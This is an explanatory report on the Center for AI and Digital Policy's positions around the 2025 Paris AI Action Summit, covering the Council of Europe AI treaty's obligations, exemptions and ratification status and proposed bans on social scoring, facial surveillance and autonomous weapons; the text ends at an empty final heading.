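# The Center for AI and Digital Policy's recommendations for the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

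## Who is CAIDP, and what did it ask of the Paris summit?

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) is a nonprofit organisation in Washington that campaigns for artificial intelligence (AI) rules based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Marc Rotenberg is its founder and executive director, and Merve Hickok is its president and policy director, according to the staff list in CAIDP's *FALL 2025 Research Group*. Both still speak publicly for CAIDP. In November 2026, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues argued in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of the next UN Secretary-General comes at a critical moment for AI governance.

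Much of CAIDP's work is writing to governments. It sends recommendations in response to official requests for comment, and unprompted when it thinks an issue needs attention. In 2025 it wrote to the government of Lesotho, the Dutch data protection authority and several committees of the US Congress, among others. It has also taken more adversarial steps. In March 2023 Hickok told a House committee that the United States did not have "the guardrails in place" to manage AI. Later that month CAIDP asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, to investigate OpenAI and to halt further releases of its GPT models until such guardrails existed.

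The organisation's largest publication is a yearly index that grades countries on how well their AI policies fit democratic values. The first edition, in 2021, rated 30 countries on 12 metrics. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) introduces the fifth edition, which covers 80 countries in almost 1,500 pages and had more than 1,000 contributors from CAIDP's training clinics. Rotenberg's slides, hosted by Ivey Business School, list 90 countries in the 2026 edition and show the United States downgraded to the third of five tiers. CAIDP also publishes a newsletter, the *CAIDP Update*.

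CAIDP Europe is the group's European organisation and issues its own submissions. Its executive director in 2024 was Karine Caunes, previously CAIDP's global programme director. The two bodies are closely linked, and the account "CAIDP Europe HQ" has posted statements on behalf of CAIDP as a whole. The name at the head of a text, rather than the account that posted it, therefore shows whose position it represents.

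Both have worked for years on the Council of Europe's AI treaty. (The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.) CAIDP was involved almost from the start. Its *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) recounts that the negotiating committee excluded civil society groups from its drafting group in January 2023, and that CAIDP protested jointly with AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials. When the committee settled its text in 2024, CAIDP said it was "disappointed" with the treatment of private companies and uneasy about the exemptions for national security and defence, but it recognised that the outcome was significant. The Parliamentary Assembly, the Council's body of national parliamentarians, then recommended changes, and in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* Caunes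 urged ministers to adopt them before approving the treaty.

CAIDP nevertheless campaigned for the finished treaty. Its *Endorse the AI Treaty!* invites the public to join a call for countries to sign and ratify "as soon as possible". It quotes supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who values the treaty as "a ground level of agreement". That is probably the best short explanation of why a group would press governments to join a text weaker than the one it had argued for, because even weak binding rules set a minimum that states can build on. The worry is that governments will treat that minimum as sufficient.

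### The summit and its change of agenda

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series. The United Kingdom held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and co-hosted the second with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024.

The Bletchley summit focused mostly on the dangers of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Twenty-eight countries, including France, signed its declaration. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that the most substantial results of this approach were voluntary commitments from leading AI companies and a set of national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced models. France was never comfortable with this framing. Seven months before the Paris summit, Carnegie described a French vision of openness and innovation that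 seemed designed, at least in part, to oppose the American and British treatment of AI as a security matter. It also said that France had nearly stopped the EU's AI Act from passing while trying to weaken its restrictions on powerful models.

France's programme was much broader than Bletchley's. *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, lists five themes: "public interest AI" (building open public infrastructure for the AI sector), the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. In the official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers spoke of AI that would serve everyone under inclusive governance and also "preserve our sovereignty", a phrase that points towards industrial policy.

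Investment then took much of the attention at the summit, which more than 1,500 politicians, business leaders and academics attended. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion, and *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists attracting money to the French AI sector among the host's goals. In MLex's *Paris AI Summit sees shift in focus to growth over safety* (2025), Frank Hersey described a "stark downgrading" of the concerns that had come first at the earlier meetings.

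CAIDP's programme doesn't fit neatly on either side of that shift. It is mainly about how companies and public authorities affect people's rights when they use AI, which was not the centre of the Bletchley agenda either. Two of the Paris themes, trust and global governance, left obvious room for these concerns. But the French government was looking for investors, so it had less reason to welcome proposals for binding law and outright bans. It had also fought parts of the AI Act and was unlikely to sponsor more rules of that kind.

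Outside groups could contribute formally through at least one channel, an online consultation that France opened to citizens and civil society. France asked how AI could become an opportunity for all and how to prevent its abuse. The results appeared in November 2024 as *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). It is unclear whether CAIDP contributed, and its own list of statements includes no submission. Such groups can also write directly to the governments attending, as CAIDP usually does before G7 meetings.

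### Four terms

CAIDP's requests depend on some legal distinctions that news coverage of summits tends to blur. A state signs a treaty to signal that it intends to join. It agrees to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament. In a non-binding declaration, such as the Paris declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), governments state shared aims without taking on legal duties. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that a rule forbids outright, whatever safeguards or benefits its maker offers.

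The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin notes that the AI treaty, unlike the "soft-law" texts before it, places legal obligations on the states that ratify it. Signing the Paris declaration creates no such obligations.

### The missing statement

No text of a CAIDP statement addressed to the Paris summit has been found. It is unconfirmed whether CAIDP issued one and, if it did, what its date, form, addressees and recommendations were.

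The indirect evidence on whether CAIDP issued a statement for the summit is mixed. Its statements page lists nothing on Paris, and the earliest 2025 entries date from just after the summit: a statement to a Senate committee on AI in health care (14 February) and a letter about a Californian bill on the energy use of data centres (26 February). If a statement existed, its absence would be a little surprising, because the page includes CAIDP's letters to other summits, including the G20 in 2021 and the G7 in 2022, 2023 and June 2025. CAIDP's website menu also has a page for the "UK AI Summit" but none for the French one. When April Yoder, who edits the index, and Christabel Randolph, CAIDP's associate director, reviewed the state of AI policy in May 2025, they mentioned the summit only in a photo caption.

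However, the statements page is plainly incomplete. CAIDP writes there that it has sent public statements urging signature and ratification of the AI treaty, but the space for the recipients is blank. A letter to France, India or the summit's organisers could easily be missing too. A short statement might also have appeared in the *CAIDP Update* in early 2025. The gaps therefore give some reason to doubt that CAIDP made Paris a major focus, but very little to conclude that it said nothing about the summit.

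### What CAIDP was asking for in the same months

What CAIDP asked of others in early 2025 is easier to establish. On 6 February, four days before the summit opened, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited public comments by 15 March on a new AI Action Plan. CAIDP's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* contains ten recommendations for that plan. They concern only the United States, and CAIDP did not address them to the summit.

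The first item on the list is AI systems that need less energy and data. The second is American leadership in global AI policy, under which CAIDP asks the government to ratify the AI treaty. CAIDP then calls for fully funding the US AI Safety Institute, keeping existing federal rules on buying AI, and clearly defining human responsibilities in the design and use of AI systems. In the sixth and seventh items, which come closest to red lines, it says that neither government nor business should deploy AI systems that are dangerous or that violate privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. The last three items concern systems that experts and users can understand, documentation that makes inputs and outputs traceable, and fairness, including transparency in content moderation.

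CAIDP calls the treaty "the US-sponsored AI Convention for freedom, human rights, and the rule of law". The treaty's title refers to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but CAIDP replaces "democracy" with "freedom". "US-sponsored" is also generous, since this is a Council of Europe treaty that the United States helped to negotiate as a non-member. The wording looks like an effort to make ratification attractive to the Trump administration, which had just revoked its predecessor's main executive order on AI. CAIDP fits its arguments to its audience, and a letter to Emmanuel Macron or Narendra Modi would presumably have sounded different, so its other papers are not a reliable basis for guessing what it would say in a summit statement.

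CAIDP published a more general list of seven recommendations on 3 April, when it released the 2025 edition of its index. The list was not addressed to any single body, so it is a fair guide to what the organisation was generally calling for that spring. A summit could have delivered little of it alone, because the power to act on the recommendations lay largely with other bodies.

| CAIDP's recommendation, April 2025 | Who could carry it out |
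|---|---|
| Global support for the AI treaty | Individual states, by signing and ratifying |
| Prohibitions on AI systems that undermine human rights and democratic values | National legislatures, and the EU for its members |
| Human oversight throughout a system's life, with a "termination obligation" (a duty to shut down a system that people can no longer control) | Legislatures and regulators |
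| Implementation and enforcement of existing frameworks, such as the EU AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process | EU institutions and member states for the Act; G7 governments and participating companies for the Process |
| Algorithmic transparency, including the ability to contest adverse outcomes | Legislatures, regulators and courts |
| A UN Special Rapporteur for AI and human rights (an independent expert who investigates and reports) | The UN Human Rights Council |
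| Liability rules for AI systems | Legislatures and courts |

The two lists overlap less than one might expect, given that CAIDP wrote them within a few weeks of each other. Both include the treaty, transparency and some form of human responsibility for AI systems. Only the April list includes the UN rapporteur, liability rules and explicit prohibitions. Funding for the Safety Institute and the concern with energy appear only in the American list. There, CAIDP asked the government only to "ensure" that harmful systems are not deployed, which leaves open whether to use a ban or some lighter measure.

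CAIDP had used the term "red lines" for some time. Its home page quotes a 2019 *New York Times* passage urging the United States to work with other democracies "to establish red lines for certain A.I. applications". That would require states to act together, and a summit is one of the few occasions when they do. Even there, the leaders could only have agreed on what to forbid, and each government would still have had to write the ban into its own law.

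*Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (Yoder and Randolph, 2025) gives the clearest account of the reasoning behind the 2025 programme. Yoder and Randolph argue that governments have nearly reached a global consensus on principles such as transparency, accountability and fairness, but are slow to implement and enforce them. If that is right, another declaration of principles was of little use to CAIDP unless it moved states towards binding commitments.

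Still, their own article contains some evidence for a more favorable view of soft law. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is not binding, but Yoder and Randolph name fifteen countries, including Chile and Senegal, that had completed the assessment UNESCO designed to put it into practice. The G7's code of conduct for AI developers is also voluntary, and it had produced a first round of published reports. These results are modest, since an assessment of readiness doesn't stop anyone from deploying a harmful system. But they suggest that the Paris summit, if its participants had wanted to, could have offered a group with CAIDP's aims a sentence in the declaration inviting states to ratify the AI treaty and a promise to report on their progress at the next summit, in India.

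## What would ratifying the Council of Europe AI treaty do?

A state that ratifies the AI treaty promises the other parties that AI systems under its authority will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and accepts a few procedures for checking that it keeps this promise. The treaty doesn't impose detailed rules like those in the EU's AI Act. Under Article 1 of the treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, each party must "adopt or maintain" appropriate measures, scaled to the severity and likelihood of harm.

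The word "maintain" gives states wide discretion in how they comply. In the treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) explains that a state can comply by applying existing laws, and that official guidance and other measures without legal force may count too. No provision is meant to create a new human right. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but it is good evidence of what the negotiators intended. The effect of ratification therefore depends heavily on a country's existing law, and in some countries it could be very small.

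### What a party has to do

The treaty applies to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. If a welfare office used an AI system to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud, the treaty would apply whether the office ran the system itself or hired a contractor to do so.

Under Article 16, a state that ratifies the treaty must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must repeat this work over a system's life, with monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, the work also includes testing before first use and hearing from people whose rights could be affected. On bans and moratoriums, Article 16 requires a state only to assess whether it needs one. Article 8 requires "adequate" transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content.

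If the office then stops someone's payments, the state should, under Article 14 on remedies, make sure that the office documents the system and that the claimant can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to a competent authority. Under Article 15, the state must seek to ensure, as appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with a machine. However, a state owes remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", and only in ways that fit its own legal system. A claimant in a country with few such obligations would gain less from Article 14 than it first appears.

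Article 26 is firmer, requiring each party to set up or designate at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources for the job. This could be an existing regulator. It is fairly easy to check whether a state has named a body, though people may disagree about whether its budget is sufficient.

The parties meet in a Conference of the Parties, and each reports to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty, consider amendments and hold public hearings. It can't fine anyone or order a government to change a law, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty also doesn't create a court where individuals can bring complaints. A victim in a Council of Europe country would still have to rely on the older European Convention on Human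 Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights oversees.

### Norway's choice and Ukraine's

Now suppose a private bank uses a similar system to score loan applicants. The bank isn't acting on the government's behalf, so the rules for public authorities don't apply automatically. Article 3(1)(b) obliges every party to "address risks and impacts" from private AI, but lets each party choose how. A party can apply the treaty's principles and obligations (Chapters II to VI) to private actors, or it can take "other appropriate measures". It has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty.

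The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces the declarations made so far. Norway declared on signing that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Once the treaty binds Norway, its government will therefore owe the other parties the same kind of risk assessment, transparency and remedies when a private company such as a bank uses AI as when a public body such as a welfare office does.

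Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures". It would still have to do something about the bank, since under the Council of Europe's explanatory report, acknowledging a risk is not enough. But the report also allows administrative and even voluntary measures, with no new legislation. Ukraine's declaration largely repeats the treaty's wording, so the other parties would learn almost nothing about what Ukraine will do until its first report under the treaty, which must also cover the private sector. Ukraine has promised less than Norway under this treaty, though this doesn't show that Ukrainian law protects loan applicants less well.

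According to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, the United States and its non-European allies pushed for this flexibility. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had placed most of its duties on federal agencies, though it also required some reporting from developers of the most powerful models. The option of "other appropriate measures" let the United States keep a similar focus on government in the treaty. The drafters expected states that rely less on the treaty's own obligations to develop their rules over time. That may happen, but parties can amend their declarations at any time, and the treaty does not prevent a government from moving from Norway's position to Ukraine's.

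### Security, defence and research

The treaty has three main exemptions. It does not cover national defence. A party is "not required" to apply it to national security, on the understanding that the party still follows international law, including human rights law, and respects democratic institutions. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer makes a system available, the treaty should in principle apply to its design and development too.

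The security exemption is probably the most important for ordinary people, because states often use the same technology for policing and for intelligence. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the treaty covers regular law enforcement as long as national security interests are not at stake. It would therefore cover a face recognition system that police use to find burglars, but might not cover the same system when an agency uses it against foreign spies. The treaty names no outside body to review a government's decision about which uses are exempt.

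In September 2023, civil society groups proposed two alternatives to a general exemption for national security, which they feared would help authoritarian governments. CAIDP set out the proposals on its treaty page. Negotiators could leave national security out of the text, or treat it only as a ground for restricting rights, with each restriction established in law, necessary and proportionate. The treaty's explanatory report includes a similar test, but as a requirement of other human rights treaties. As a result, a government may keep its security systems out of this treaty's risk assessments, oversight and reports.

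### Who has joined?

To enter into force, the treaty needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states. It takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after this condition is met. When the Paris summit closed on 11 February 2025, the treaty had 13 signatories, including Canada and Japan, which signed that day, but no ratifications. Liechtenstein signed later that month.

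As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, and the treaty was not in force. The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but the EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so the treaty still needed four more ratifications, including three from member states. Even if all four came in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

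| | Signed | Ratified | Declaration on private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 September 2024 | No | None so far |
| United Kingdom | 5 September 2024 | No | None so far |
| European Union | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2026 | Applies the treaty's obligations, through the AI Act |
| France | No | No | None of its own; the EU's applies |

As of August 2025, the United Kingdom, France and Norway had not ratified the treaty, and France had not signed it. An update that month to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) wrongly reported that all three had ratified and that the treaty would enter into force on 1 November 2025.

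Two signatory counts can also differ without either being wrong. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025) gives 37 signatories for January 2025 because it counts the EU's signature as 27 states. The treaty database counts it as one, which gives 11 for the same month.

France's absence doesn't mean that it rejects the treaty. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argued that the treaty overlaps so much with the AI Act that the EU has exclusive power to conclude it, and that "only the Union should become a party". In February 2025, campaigners could therefore have asked Emmanuel Macron's government to support the EU's ratification, but a separate French ratification was not really available. If the EU fails to get 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, however, the Commission will propose that member states join alongside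 the EU.

The European Parliament consented to the treaty in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU then ratified the treaty at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Ratification changes little for people in France in the short run, because the EU will implement the treaty through the AI Act and its other existing laws. It may matter more later, because the EU would still have to meet the treaty's minimum standards if it weakened those laws.

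The treaty can't take effect until three Council of Europe member states ratify it. Because the EU represents 27 of the 46 members, those three ratifications have to come from the other 19. Fifteen of those have signed. Most of the fifteen are small countries, and the UK has the largest AI sector among them.

In January 2026, a UK government minister described the treaty as a way to set "a clear international baseline". A few days later, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, quoted her and asked the government when it would ratify, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). He asked again in June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, and by late October the UK had still not ratified. It has also not declared how it would treat private companies, so it is hard to predict how ratification would affect them.

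Prospects are worse in the United States. GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2026) calls ratification under Donald Trump highly unlikely. Even the Biden administration, which signed the treaty, seems to have expected it to have a modest effect. Its State Department, which Rotenberg quotes, called the treaty a baseline for "rights-respecting AI activities by governments" and said it was in line with existing American policy. The United States could also use the treaty's one permitted reservation, which is for countries with federal systems. The federal government would then be bound, but would only have to inform and encourage the individual states on matters within their jurisdiction.

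### Why CAIDP supports a treaty it criticised

CAIDP was closer to the negotiations than most campaign groups. Rotenberg served on the expert committee that did preparatory work for the treaty between 2019 and 2021, and then on the committee that negotiated it. In January 2023, CAIDP and its allies were excluded from the smaller drafting group, where states worked on the wording, but they kept their seats in the wider committee, where 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. CAIDP objected that it had by then contributed "actively and constructively" for more than two years, and the groups asked at least to observe the drafting sessions.

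A year later, negotiators were considering options that would have let states limit the treaty to public authorities. In response, CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Council of Europe's conference of NGOs started an open letter, according to the DARE network, which signed it. The copy published by ECNL (2024) lists Rotenberg and Hickok among the individual signatories. The final text is somewhat better than the groups feared, since no party can ignore private companies completely, but it falls well short of the equal treatment CAIDP wanted, hence CAIDP's disappointment in March 2024.

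The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) agreed. It called the separate approach to companies a "significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratify it. This suggestion was practical because it doesn't require reopening the text. A government can close the loophole for its own country with one sentence, as Norway did.

By the time the treaty opened for signature, CAIDP had come to support ratification. In CAIDP's *Council of Europe Unveils First Global AI Treaty, Garnering Initial Signatories* (2024), Hickok said that states should sign and ratify it as soon as possible, "although we did not achieve all the outcomes we believe are necessary." CAIDP also launched a project to monitor how states adopt and implement the treaty. Negotiations had ended by then, so if few states ratified, the treaty would probably not enter into force, and a better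 one was unlikely to follow.

### Can anyone enforce it?

Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at ECNL, argued that the treaty's principles and obligations were so broad, and had so many caveats, that she doubted anyone could enforce them. EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024) gives some of ECNL's specific objections, including the freedom to exclude all AI systems used for national security and the lack of a principle on protecting health and the environment. Mina Narayanan, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told GZERO Media that the treaty was "light on details".

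The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, had supported the idea of a treaty from the start, so its criticism is harder to dismiss. Before the last negotiating session, it raised concerns about the draft's scope, clarity and lack of clear prohibitions (EDPS, 2024).

Supporters reply that the treaty sets a binding minimum. The European Commission calls it a "common minimum standard", and Article 22 allows any party to give people wider protection. PACE hoped for "advances over time, through reporting requirements and peer pressure". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, thinks the treaty's flexible, technology-neutral principles make it more robust, though he expects the exemptions for security and most private activity to limit its effectiveness.

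The claim that the treaty sets a binding minimum is true of a few duties. Once the treaty is in force, other governments could easily notice if a party failed to name an oversight body, file a report or make a declaration on private companies. Most of the other duties depend on words like "adequate" and "appropriate", and existing law can satisfy them. A government could probably ratify the treaty, change almost nothing and make a decent case that it was complying. The critics therefore seem mostly right about enforcement.

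Article 22 mainly helps governments that already want to do more, and they could pass stricter laws without a treaty. Strengthening the treaty for every party is much harder, because an amendment takes effect only after all of them have accepted it. The parties could instead negotiate an additional agreement, which the preamble allows for, but it would bind only the states that joined.

The Council of Europe's record gives the AI treaty's supporters some encouragement. Its data protection treaty, Convention 108, opened for signature in 1981 and entered into force in 1985. By Rotenberg's count, 46 member states and nine other countries have ratified it. By that standard, one ratification of the AI treaty after two years is not a failure. But the Council took until 2018 to adopt a protocol modernising Convention 108, and 37 years is a long time to wait for rules on a technology that changes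 as quickly as AI.

The reply is therefore a better argument for ratifying the treaty than for relying on it. Independent oversight and regular reports are useful, especially in countries with little AI law of their own, and ratification doesn't stop a government from going further. How much a new ratification adds will depend largely on the declaration that comes with it. A declaration like Norway's would address much of CAIDP's complaint about private companies, while one that copies Ukraine's wording could leave the problem roughly unchanged. Yet in the pledge it invites the public to support, CAIDP asks only that countries sign and ratify, and doesn't mention the declaration.

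## Which uses of AI did CAIDP want forbidden?

Without the text of a summit statement, it is unclear whether CAIDP proposed red lines to the governments in Paris or named particular uses. In documents written for other audiences, CAIDP has backed bans on secret profiling, general-purpose government scoring of people, mass facial surveillance and weapons that kill without human control. CAIDP Europe also wants strict enforcement of the bans in the EU's AI Act.

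When CAIDP writes to governments in general, though, it tends to state only a principle. In April 2025, it recommended prohibiting AI systems that "undermine human rights and democratic values", but gave no examples. That September, it asked the UN General Assembly to set red lines on systems that undermine human rights and to end the use of those already deployed. The only specific ban it requested from the Assembly was on lethal autonomous weapons.

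Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, applied a similar principle in a 2021 appeal that CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence* recounts. She wanted a moratorium on AI that seriously threatens human rights until adequate safeguards exist, and a ban on applications that can't comply with international human rights law. CAIDP later proposed much the same ban to the UN's AI advisory body. Better safeguards could end a moratorium, whereas the ban is for systems that violate rights even when they work as intended. But someone still has to decide which systems those are, and a government could endorse the principle while keeping street cameras it considers lawful.

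Yoder and Randolph note that South Korea's AI law, passed in January 2025, doesn't prohibit uses of AI as the EU's does. Yet Korea was among the top five countries in CAIDP's 2025 ranking, along with Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Of these, only the Netherlands was subject to the EU's bans, so CAIDP evidently doesn't consider a legal list of banned uses essential for a high ranking.

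### The Universal Guidelines for AI

The clearest named prohibitions are in the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, which The Public Voice, a civil society coalition, issued in Brussels in 2018. Rotenberg helped draft the text, and CAIDP uses it as a standard for grading countries. Two of its twelve principles are prohibitions, one is the termination obligation that CAIDP still recommends, and the other nine are rights and duties such as transparency and accuracy.

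The Guidelines prohibit any institution from keeping a secret profiling system. Most safeguards depend on people knowing that a system exists, since they cannot contest a profile they do not know about. The Public Voice gives roughly this reason in its explanatory memorandum, which says that independent accountability must be possible.

The Guidelines also forbid national governments to keep a "general-purpose score" on citizens or residents. Such a score would be used across different parts of a person's life, so a bad mark in one could decide the outcome in all the others. The memorandum acknowledges that private companies may create similar scores, but says competition and regulation might restrain them. It finds no similar check on a government's score and concludes that a ban is necessary. This is probably too pessimistic about countries with independent courts, which can stop their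 governments, though often only after people have been harmed.

An earlier draft, held by EPIC (the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington privacy group), would have barred national governments from keeping any score on their residents. Read literally, that could have covered state exam results. The words "general-purpose" avoid this problem, but a government could still comply while running several separate scores.

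The termination obligation applies once human control of a system "is no longer possible". In the draft, it applied slightly earlier, if the institution "will lose control". The final wording is a bit awkward because an institution that has lost control of a system may not be able to shut it down.

### Facial surveillance

In March 2021 CAIDP supported a European citizens' initiative to ban biometric mass surveillance. By 2022 it had made its own call for a ban on facial surveillance and other mass biometric identification. CAIDP said it did so because research for its index had found facial surveillance to be the most controversial use of AI and the one most closely associated with the denial of fundamental rights. That finding is a good reason to worry about the technology, but it doesn't quite show that safeguards would fail.

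CAIDP's treaty page argues that police facial recognition often requires surveillance of whole populations, which is "by its very definition" contrary to privacy and to freedom of expression and assembly. To find one suspect in a crowd, the cameras have to scan everybody in it. Accuracy tests or stricter authorisation would make the search more orderly, but bystanders would still be scanned.

EPIC's *Ban Face Surveillance* adds that the technology tends to be invisible to the people it identifies and can capture tens or hundreds of thousands at once. Despite the title, EPIC asks countries to suspend further deployment for mass surveillance and review existing systems, which is closer to a moratorium than a ban. CAIDP Europe's *Strategic Priority 2* goes further and calls on states to ban mass surveillance practices, including automated facial recognition and "algorithmic profiling".

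### The AI Act's list

EU law already prohibited several AI practices when the Paris summit opened. Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists them, had applied since 2 February 2025, eight days earlier. The European Commission issued draft guidelines on the article on 4 February, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025).

The list includes manipulating people with subliminal techniques, exploiting their vulnerabilities, inferring emotions at work or school, and harvesting face images from the internet or CCTV. A violation can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its global annual turnover, according to CIL's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology In International Law* (2025). In *Strategic Priority 1*, CAIDP Europe says it will press authorities to enforce several of these bans, along with the one on social scoring.

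CAIDP Europe also tried to influence how the EU's AI Office would interpret the list. It wanted the guidelines to mention private companies explicitly and to treat dark patterns (interface designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make) as manipulation. It also wanted them to recognise that analysing someone's language or culture can be a way of inferring race. These requests are sensible because a company could otherwise avoid a ban by slightly changing the input. CAIDP Europe also asked for a prohibition on systems that impede fundamental rights, but guidelines probably cannot create one, since the Commission can explain Article 5 but only EU legislators can add to it.

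CAIDP Europe urged the Dutch data protection authority to keep the ban on social scoring unambiguous and free of loopholes. It worried about officials reusing data from one context in another, and about the blurred line between known facts about people and a system's predictions about them. Its examples include the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Rotterdam's welfare algorithms, a French social security system and Austria's classification of job seekers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition* reports that respondents to the authority's consultation thought transparency alone couldn't guarantee fewer unfair outcomes.

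Most of these examples are single-purpose systems, each run by one agency, so they wouldn't count as general-purpose scores under the 2018 Guidelines. CAIDP Europe is therefore worried about a much wider group of systems. It is less clear whether the AI Act forbids them. According to *Scoring EU citizen in the AI era*, EU legislators meant to keep scoring for credit or welfare fraud legal, as "high-risk" uses subject to various requirements.

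### One score under three texts

Suppose the welfare office that scores benefit claimants for fraud starts using two years of their shopping records, late library books and online posts in the scores, and cuts payments to people who score badly.

In the EU this would very likely be illegal. Article 5(1)(c), which Amnesty, Bits of Freedom and NJCM (2025) quote in their submission to the Dutch authority, covers AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It forbids the practice if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, as library books are unrelated to a benefit claim, or if the treatment is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Adding human review, a notice to claimants or an appeal wouldn't make the system legal, and the company that sold it would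 also be in breach. If the office used only its own benefit records, the system would probably be legal, provided it met the high-risk requirements and its consequences weren't disproportionate.

If the office were instead in a country outside the EU that had ratified the AI treaty, and the treaty were in force, a government that considered such scoring incompatible with human rights would have to assess whether a ban, a moratorium or some other measure was needed. It might well ban the practice, but it might also decide that an appeals process was enough, and the office could then continue.

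The Universal Guidelines would help the claimants least. They are a proposal by private groups and have no legal force until a legislature adopts them. Their ban on scoring also wouldn't cover this case if the office used the score only for benefits. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which all 193 member states adopted, fits better. Under it, AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". CAIDP describes this as an explicit ban. The wording is categorical, but the recommendation isn't binding, so a claimant who lost money would still have to rely on a national law.

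### Dangerous capabilities and the call at the UN

All of these prohibitions concern what people do to others with AI. Many researchers worry more about what an AI system is able to do, such as help a novice build a biological weapon or copy itself without permission. The difference affects who has to obey a rule and how to check compliance. A face recognition model does little harm on a laboratory computer, so a ban applies mainly to the police force that deploys it, and a court can examine what the police did. A model that can design a pathogen may be dangerous before its release, so the rule has to bind the developer, and regulators need tests and thresholds to apply it.

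A campaign launched at the UN on 22 September 2025 combined both approaches, urging governments to agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) names three organisers: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations now support the campaign.

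Rotenberg signed as an individual, with his CAIDP title. CAIDP isn't on the campaign's list of signatory organisations, although the launch release mentions 20 unnamed partner organisations. CAIDP's statement to the General Assembly has the same date as the launch.

Global Call for AI Red Lines doesn't endorse any particular prohibition, but its examples include social scoring, mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. It also adapts the termination obligation from the Universal Guidelines. In the campaign's version, nobody may develop a system that people can't immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control of it. This is an improvement because the duty applies at the design stage, when the developer can still act on it.

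Some of the precedents the campaign cites aren't red lines in the strict sense. OpenAI's safety policy, for instance, requires the company to stop developing models with critical hacking abilities, but only until it has specified adequate safeguards. CAIDP's bans on scoring and facial surveillance have no such condition.

The campaign's discussions also seem to be moving away from CAIDP's main concerns. The campaign says the same six subjects came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Social scoring and facial surveillance are not among them. If governments built a treaty on those six subjects, CAIDP could get its ban on autonomous weapons and perhaps a termination rule, but it would have to pursue most of its older demands elsewhere.

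The organisers hoped states would endorse initial red lines at the India summit in February 2026, and that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July would produce a clear list. They hoped a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers would then start treaty negotiations by the end of the year. The Dialogue met in Geneva, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the opening, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The campaign reports six workshops and contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. But in early December 2026 there was no sign of general agreement on AI red lines, and the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

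### Do bans work?

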